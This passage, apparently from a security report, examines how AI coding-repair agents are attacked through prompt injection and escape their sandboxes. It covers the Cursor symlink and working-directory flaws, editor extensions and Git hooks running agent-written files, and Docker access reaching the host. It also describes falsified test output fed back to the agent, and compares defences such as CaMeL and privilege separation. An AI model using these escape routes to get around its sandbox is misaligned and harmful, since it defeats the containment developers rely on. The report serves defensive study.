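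OpenAI's own developers use a middle course. OpenAI allows their agents to reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### What the main agents allow by default

The table shows the documented defaults, as of early October 2026, for agents on a developer's own machine. Cursor's row describes Auto-review, its recommended mode since May, and Gemini CLI's row describes its default Seatbelt profile on macOS.

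| Agent | When the sandbox applies | Files | Network | When a command needs more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Once someone turns it on | Reads nearly the whole machine, writes to the project and a temporary folder | No sites until approved | Claude Code asks about a new site, and Claude may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox |
| Codex | By default | Writes to the project and temporary folders | Off | Codex asks for approval |
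| Cursor | By default, for shell commands that can run in it | Reads outside the project, writes to the project and temporary folders | Nearly a hundred listed sites and groups of sites | A classifier reviews the command before it runs outside the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | When a flag or setting enables it | Reads broadly, writes to the project | Open | Gemini CLI asks to widen the limits for that run |

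On paper, Codex has the strictest defaults of the four. Gemini CLI's default profile protects files from changes but does little to stop a payload from stealing them. Gemini CLI can also run in a container, where it can normally reach only the project's folder.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so MCP servers and the tools for reading and editing files run outside it. Microsoft exploited this by making the Read tool open a file containing the Anthropic key. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended runs and suggests putting a container or virtual machine around it.

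Two other defaults can let commands run outside Claude Code's sandbox. If the machine lacks a program that the sandbox needs, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the developer has set it to stop instead. A rule that lets a command run without a permission prompt also lets Claude retry it outside the sandbox without one. A developer who once allowed all test runs may therefore have allowed unsandboxed ones, and Claude has a reason to retry a test that way if the sandbox made it fail. Developers can turn off these retries.

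### Keeping credentials away from the payload

Most repairs don't need to read an SSH key, but the defaults in Claude Code and Cursor permit it. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. Cursor's default setting always leaves the folder that holds SSH keys readable, according to its *sandbox.json reference*. This default is weak because, with so many permitted sites, a payload could probably read a key and upload it without leaving the sandbox. Version 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, added a stricter mode that hides the keys, but developers have to choose it.

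Cursor blocks the address from which a cloud server can fetch its own credentials. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes an example Codex profile that prevents commands from reading `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords.

Some commands need a credential, for example to download a private package. Claude Code can give the command a placeholder instead of the real key, and the proxy substitutes the key when the command sends a request to a permitted site. This stops the payload from copying the key, but the payload can still make requests with it while running. Developers have to set this up for each credential.

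### One payload in a container

Suppose the invoice project's tests load the malicious holiday module and the payload starts. The harness runs on the developer's laptop and sends each command into a container. The container mounts the project's folder but has no outgoing network access and no credentials.

Keeping the harness outside the sandbox is important because the harness needs a key and a connection to reach the model. OpenAI warns that if Codex's own sandbox is turned off inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

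Even in this restricted container, the attacker gains several things:

- The payload can read the source code and any passwords that developers have left in it.
- It can alter or delete the project. Docker's sandboxes also mount the project's folder directly by default, and Docker's *Default security posture* notes that changes appear on the host immediately. The developer could lose work that exists nowhere else.
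- It can falsify test results, so the agent believes that a broken repair works.
- It can print new instructions. The test output goes back to the model, and the agent may have other tools, such as a web browser, that work outside the container.
- It can leave code in the project for someone to run later.

The payload can't read the developer's SSH keys or contact another machine. Deleting the container stops the payload but doesn't remove what it left in the project or undo what it caused the agent to do.

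Suppose the maintainers add a token for publishing packages, so the agent can release the fix. The payload can read the token but can't contact the package index to use it. The token could still leak if the payload writes it into a file and the agent includes that file in a public patch.

Finally, the maintainers allow access to one site, the package index, because the agent needs the date library. The payload can now publish a malicious release, which runs code on the computer of everyone who installs it. If the permitted site were GitHub instead, the payload could upload the token to the attacker's GitHub account, and the attacker could publish the release from another machine.

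The site would have been much less dangerous without the token, especially for an open-source project whose code is already public. The maintainers could keep the token in a separate release job that never runs the agent's commands. They could also have the agent install packages from a download-only mirror, although the payload could still fetch more malicious code if the mirror carries it.

### Code that runs before the sandbox starts

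A sandbox can't undo what a program did before the sandbox started. In the Gemini CLI flaw with a severity score of 10, the attacker's command ran before the sandbox started.

Some products also deliberately leave setup steps outside their restrictions. The firewall for Copilot's cloud agent covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or the setup steps that a project configures. If a setup step installs the project's dependencies, a malicious package can connect to any site during installation. GitHub also says that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall.

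### Cursor's faulty boundary

Cursor's sandbox had two flaws that let an agent write outside the project. Cato AI Labs found both and named them DuneSlide (The Hacker News, *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands*, 2026).

CVE-2026-50548 arose because the agent could choose a command's working directory, the folder in which the command runs. The sandbox let each command write to that folder, even if the agent chose one outside the project, according to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026).

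CVE-2026-50549 involved symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Before writing through such a link, Cursor tried to work out where it led. MITRE (2026) records that when this check failed, the write could go ahead without approval, even if the link led outside the project. It would have been safer for Cursor to refuse any write whose destination it couldn't confirm.

Either flaw let an attacker replace the helper program that applied the sandbox, so later commands ran without one. The user only had to give the agent a harmless request. Both flaws have a severity score of 9.3. Cursor had given the operating system's protections the wrong limits, and the protections themselves were not at fault. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April 2026, nearly three months before the public record of the working-directory flaw appeared.

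### Files that trusted software acts on later

An agent can also obey every limit and still cause a command to run outside the sandbox. The series *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways Pillar Security got past the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor.

| Agent | How the boundary failed | Vendor's response |
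| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | The agent changed the Python program in the project's virtual environment, and an editor extension outside the sandbox ran it | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name made the editor's Git extension start a program | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran hooks from a configuration file in the project | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
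| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had written into a settings file | Google rated it difficult to exploit |
| Antigravity | The Seatbelt rules permitted everything they didn't name, which left a way to run code outside | Google rated it difficult to exploit |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker, which runs outside the sandbox with high privileges | Fixed |
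| Codex | A list of safe commands approved a Git command by its name and ignored its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |

Four of the seven depend on a file the agent wrote inside the project. In the virtual environment case (a virtual environment holds a project's own copy of Python and its packages), the extension was only checking which Python versions were available. Editors do this routinely, so the developer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

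Access to Docker can defeat a sandbox, because a confined agent that can send commands to Docker can use it to do things on the host that the agent itself isn't allowed to do. According to Google, someone who runs Gemini CLI inside a Docker container and also wants its container sandbox has to give it this access. The outer container is then a weak barrier.

Google gave the two Antigravity findings a lower priority because an attacker would need social engineering, or a user who trusts a repository containing injected text. That reasoning is fair for an editor whose users mostly open their own code, but less convincing for a repair agent, which people use on unfamiliar projects and strangers' bug reports. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says Google moved on after downgrading the findings, and Cohen and colleagues list no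 fix for either.

Vendors now protect many of these files even inside the project's folder. Codex makes its own configuration folders and Git's data read-only. Cursor and Claude Code protect editor settings and Git hooks, and Cursor also protects some of Claude Code's configuration. Claude Code also stops commands from creating files that would make Git treat the project's main folder as a repository's internal data. This seems to address the same kind of problem as the one with the oddly named Git folder.

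Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval whenever an agent changes something that the host runs automatically, and keeping the helpers under the same limits as the agent. They also recommend recording which files the agent wrote and which programs later used them. Pillar sells a product that does this, so it could benefit from the advice, but the record would help an investigator whichever product made it.

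A list of protected files can't include everything that might run later, because a repair agent has to be able to edit source files, tests and build scripts. If the developer runs the tests in an ordinary terminal after the agent finishes, any payload in those files runs with the developer's full privileges. The developer could avoid this by running the project in the container until someone has reviewed the changes.

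Another option is to give the agent a copy of the project and take back only a patch. Git hooks and the contents of a virtual environment normally stay in the copy because they aren't part of a patch, and a reviewer can see every change the patch makes.

### Why a sandbox can't stop a harmful patch

Even a perfect sandbox would let a harmful patch through, because a patch is the output the developer asked for. A helper hidden in the patch, like those in Trad and colleagues' experiments, does nothing the sandbox would block during the tests, and it runs on the company's server after the merge.

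The damage then depends on how well the company isolates that server, and the agent's container no longer matters. For the malicious tests that SWE-agent wrote for Przymus and colleagues, the company would need to isolate the CI runner. Running the tests without secrets or outgoing network access would prevent most of the harm.

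## Can a repair agent be designed so that injected text cannot decide what runs?

A designer can stop injected text from determining which commands a repair agent runs, even if the model never detects the attack. It's much harder to stop the text from influencing the code the agent writes, which runs during testing. Restricting untrusted text also tends to leave more bugs unfixed, because much of the information a repair agent needs arrives as free text.

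Filters, training and approval prompts work only if a model or a person recognises that something is wrong. The designs below instead limit what text can cause after the agent has read it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, so they recommend building agents for one kind of task.

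### Six patterns for handling untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns. The last column applies each one to a repair agent.

| Pattern | How it works | Effect on a repair agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of prepared actions and never sees the results | It could start the tests but not read the failure |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | An error message couldn't add an installation to the plan but could change the content of an edit |
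| Map-reduce | Separate copies of the model each read one document and return a restricted answer | Each copy could say whether one log contains a timeout |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | The model that runs commands would never see the bug report |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program for the whole task, and ordinary software runs it on the untrusted data | The program would have to foresee every step of the repair |
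| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's prompt once the model has chosen an action | An error message that the developer pasted in would be gone before the model wrote its summary |

Injected text can still cause harm when an agent's plan is fixed in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. Injected text could make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A repair agent's plan would have to include editing code and running the tests, which together are enough to run any code.

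Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a coding agent. An agent under an attacker's influence can get around approval prompts by adding an import of a malicious package to the code and leaving the developer to install it when the build fails. In their safest design, a model without tools converts third-party documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, where names might be limited to 30 characters, for example. The coding agent sees only this list, so it loses all explanations and examples. They don't measure how much that would hurt the agent's work.

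### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an agent into two models. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, March 2025) described CaMeL, which adds a written program and labels on the data. Willison welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after seeing little progress for two and a half years.

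Suppose the invoice project's developer asks a CaMeL agent to find the failing test in the latest CI log and post its name in the team's chat.

1. A privileged model, which can plan actions but sees only the developer's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the log, extracts the test's name and posts it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the log in a variable that the privileged model can refer to but not read.
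3. To extract the name, the program calls a quarantined model, which reads the log but has no tools. An instruction in the log can make this model give a false answer, but the model can't act on the instruction.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin. The test's name came from the log, so it carries the log's label, as does anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. A rule might allow text from a log into the team's chat but not into a shell command. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter can block it or ask the user, according to TechSpot.

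The labels matter because an attacker can do harm without adding a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers an email and can also read private notes. Text in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply, and the agent sends the reply as planned. If the notes carry a "private" label that passes to any answer based on them, the interpreter can block the reply.

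This protection depends on someone writing the right rules. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a different system whose check looked for a message's destination in fields with names such as "recipient". The email tool in the test had fields named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed them. CaMeL's language, a restricted form of Python, also causes difficulties. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

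### What these designs cost on office tasks

Most measurements of CaMeL come from AgentDojo, the simulator that Isbarov and colleagues compared with live build runners. AgentDojo's tasks involve email, chat, travel and banking rather than code.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compared with the undefended agent, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 41.5% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 61.9% to 30.9%. They let the privileged model try only three times rather than ten to save computing time. They report that CaMeL completed about 35% of tasks in the original 2025 paper, so allowing ten tries wouldn't have closed the gap. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from its own adapted run, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The drop in completed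 tasks might be smaller with a model that writes better programs.

A cruder defence, the tool filter, has the model choose its tools at the start and disables the rest. In *The Same Zero*, this reduced successful attacks on banking tasks from 4.3% to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. CaMeL's zero is stronger because it follows from the design, as long as the rules and the interpreter are correct. For the tool filter, zero successful attacks in 576 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.7%, and an attacker who needs only the permitted tools could still succeed.

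Defences may reduce task completion more when an agent has to adapt as it works. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on its own tasks, which are more dynamic. Most of the defended agents still completed over half of AgentDojo's tasks, but all of them did much worse than the undefended agent on the dynamic ones.

### When the next command depends on the error message

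Repair is a highly dynamic task, in which the right next step depends on the results of earlier ones. In the invoice example, the agent learned that its edit had broken a second test only by running the tests again, so no plan written beforehand could have included the right response. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) found that most agents in software and systems security revise their next step after each observation.

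Plan-first designs also depend on predicting what each action will do. According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), developers have so far applied them only in simple settings with a small set of actions whose side effects are clear in advance. Running the tests is a single action, but its effects depend on the code the agent has just written.

A repair agent has to learn something from untrusted text, so the practical question is how little of it the agent needs. Two studies from overlapping groups at Berkeley tested this with GPT-5.2 on bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the GitHub issues used in earlier experiments. Both treated the bug report as the untrusted text.

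| What the agent that writes the patch learns from the report | Bugs fixed without the defence | Bugs fixed with it | Attacks that succeeded without the defence | Attacks that succeeded with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61.2% | 0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| A record of numbers and fixed choices | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0%, or 4.7% for an attack designed against the hints |

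The row for the record comes from *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), and the other two rows come from Hu and colleagues. The sets of bugs differed slightly (180 and 232), so small differences between the rows mean little.

In the design by Jacob and colleagues, a quarantined agent reads the report, explores the project and fills in a form. It picks a type of bug from a list of about fifty, estimates the size of the fix and lists suspicious places in the code. Each place is identified by a file number, a first and last line, and a role, such as "region suspected to contain the bug". None of these fields can hold a sentence. A planning agent then writes three possible plans from the form and a clean copy of the project. A judge that has seen the report picks one plan and can return only its number, so an attacker could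 make it choose the worst of the three but not add a fourth. Finally, an agent that has never seen the report writes the patch.

This reduced the number of bugs fixed by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of issues tested, because the reporter's explanation often matters for the fix. They also point out that 45.0% is close to the 48.0% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved without any defence, so a stronger model could make up for some of the loss.

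Despite the zero result, the guarantee covers only the agent that writes the final patch, which injected instructions can't reach. The quarantined agent is a version of mini-swe-agent, which works by running shell commands, so injected text can still decide what runs in that agent's container. Jacob and colleagues also exclude false information from their guarantee. An attacker might describe a working security check as a bug and get the agent to weaken it, as some of the malicious reports by Przymus and colleagues did. The form can still point to that check and label it as faulty, and nobody has tested how often this would work.

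Hu and colleagues let free text through but kept it short. At each step, an "Explore Agent" that has read the report sends a hint to a "Safe Agent", which runs the commands. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it only has to supply what is missing. Together, the two agents fixed slightly more bugs than the undefended agent, at about twice the cost.

The security of this design relies on the observation that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts, which has not been proven. To test it, Hu and colleagues optimised short malicious hints and planted them in the reports with an instruction to copy them. The Explore Agent obeyed every time. A detector blocked most of the hints, but in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%) the Safe Agent eventually carried out the attack. No attack succeeded when Hu and colleagues ran those 11 tasks five more times each, so success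 seems to depend partly on chance. But an attacker can keep trying, so even a low success rate per attempt is a risk.

The attacks in that study made the agent write a code to a new file or delete an existing one, which a cautious model can recognise as unrelated to the bug. A suggestion to install a package, however, can look like part of the repair, and it fits easily into 100 characters. The 4.7% may therefore be too low for the attacks most likely to lead to remote code execution.

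Neither study covers the error messages that Fu and colleagues exploited. In both designs, the agent that writes the patch reads the output of its own commands directly. If a test calls a compromised service, the service's instructions reach the agent in full.

Another approach is to keep the free text and track where it came from. The coding harness in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) labels a summary of a stranger's issue as derived from untrusted text, and fixed rules limit what a tool call can do with it. The rules blocked 93.9% of attacks in cases they hadn't been fitted to and, after an audit, all attacks in a 252-case suite, without false alarms. But the tests used prepared tool calls rather than real repairs, and the paper makes no claim about how many bugs such an agent would fix. Fu and colleagues suggest, but didn't build, a system that ties feedback to its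 sender's authority, so that a backend's error message could describe the backend but not justify changing the developer's files.

### Is lost repair ability the price of security?

There is a fairly strong case that a repair agent can be designed this way, but the designs that guarantee it were less effective. CaMeL completed about half as many tasks as the undefended agent, and Jacob and colleagues' agent fixed a third fewer bugs. The design that fixed as many bugs as before has no guarantee. The patch-writing agent fixed more bugs when it could learn more from the report. In Hu and colleagues' design, a higher limit on the length of hints improved repairs but made attacks more likely to work.

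The opposing view is that restricting untrusted text to fixed fields barely affects performance on narrow tasks. Jacob and colleagues also built a shopping agent that received each customer review as two scores, and a calendar agent that received proposed meeting times as choices from a list. Both resisted every attack and completed about as many tasks as before (22.4% compared with 21.8% for shopping, and 91.0% compared with 90.0% for the calendar). In those tasks, almost everything useful in the untrusted text fitted into the permitted fields.

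Some repairs, such as fixing a failing test, are probably like that, because the test already specifies what the code should do and the agent can read it instead of a stranger's description of the problem. Some evidence also suggests that a fixed sequence of steps isn't harmful in itself. *From Plan to Action* (2026) found that programming agents resolved more GitHub issues when they followed a standard plan, though they were free to depart from it and did so more often on a harder benchmark. A fixer for failing tests should therefore lose less than the third that Jacob and colleagues measured on written bug reports, but this is a guess, because neither study separated its results by the type of information a repair needed.

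### The Rule of Two applied to a repair agent

A team that can't redesign its agent can still check which dangerous abilities the agent combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent that works without supervision should have at most two of them in a single session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions.

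A repair agent on a developer's laptop usually has all three. It reads strangers' text, it can reach SSH keys, and it edits files and uses the network. The developer can remove any one of these:

- Without untrusted input, the agent can keep its access. This is Meta's own solution for a hypothetical coding agent that works on production systems, where a filter checks the author of everything the agent reads. It suits a company repairing its own code, but it rules out public bug reports, and the filter would also have to catch strangers' text that arrives in a program's output.
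- Without sensitive access, the agent can read anything and run commands in a container that holds no credentials or private data. This fits open-source projects well, because their code is already public.
- Without the ability to change anything, the agent can only suggest edits, so it gives up the repair loop.

Meta also lets an agent change its combination during a session. It could read documentation on the internet, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening private code. Any injected text it has read would stay in its context, though, and could still influence the patch.

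The rule applies to one session at a time, but attacks on repair agents often cross from one session or job to another, as in the route Khan described from Cline's issue workflow to its release job. A patch crosses the same boundary by design, because an agent with no secrets writes it and a server with many secrets may run it. The rule is a good way to spot a dangerous configuration, but a repair agent can satisfy it and still produce a harmful patch. Meta warns that compliant designs can fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it.

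### One design for the failing-test fixer

The following design applies these ideas to the invoice project's failing test. Nobody appears to have measured this exact combination.

1. A parser, which is ordinary software, turns the failure log into a record with four fields: the test's name, the file, the line and the exception type. An attacker could hide a sentence in the name of a test or file, so the record gives both as numbers from a list that the maintainers approved earlier. The exception type also comes from a fixed list, with "other" for anything unfamiliar. The parser discards the error message.
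2. A model receives the record, reads the project's source and tests, and proposes an edit. It has no shell. It can change ordinary source files but not tests, dependency lists, instruction files or settings.
3. A runner applies the edit in a fresh container, with the dependencies already installed and no credentials or network access. It runs one test command that the maintainers chose in advance. The parser turns the result into a new record, and the model can try again a limited number of times.
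4. A person reviews the patch, and a separate job with the necessary token publishes it. This job treats the patch as text, never runs the project's code and shares no cache or folders with the runner.

For the 29 February bug, the record might contain test 17, file 6, line 31 and an assertion error. The model opens the test, finds the invoice date and the expected due date, and follows the call to the faulty function. It doesn't need the error message, because the test contains the same information.

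Other repairs would fail. If the date library were missing, the model might infer this from the import error but couldn't install anything, so a developer would have to update the container. If a backend rejected a request because of one badly named field, the field's name might appear only in the discarded message. The design would block both the attack by Fu and colleagues and a legitimate version of the same error message.

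| Execution route | Status in this design |
| --- | --- |
| Shell command | Closed, because the model can't request one |
| Code the agent writes | Open inside the runner, because the tests execute the edit |
| Code already in the repository | Open inside the runner |
| Package installation | Closed during the repair, but a malicious package installed earlier would still run |
| Configuration file | Closed if the list of editable files leaves out everything that can start another program |
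| Value evaluated by a framework | Mostly closed, because the record has fixed types, but the harness must treat the proposed edit only as text |
| Merged patch | Open, and dependent on the reviewer |

The most important route still open is the code the agent writes. The model still reads the project's source, and an attacker may have written some of it, including the comments. Injected text there can't change the test command, but it can lead the model to add a payload to an ordinary source file, which runs as soon as the runner starts the tests. Removing the model's access to the source would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't repair anything.

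The runner limits the payload in the same way as the restricted container described earlier, and the payload can reach the model only through the record's four fields. It can still falsify the test results, but it can't print new instructions for the next round. To get any further, it has to escape from the container or stay in the patch until someone merges it. Because the code under review may have falsified the test results, the reviewer can't rely on them and has to read the patch.

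Failures that the restricted agent can't fix should go to a developer. Passing them automatically to an ordinary agent with a shell would undo most of the protection, because an attacker could deliberately cause such a failure.
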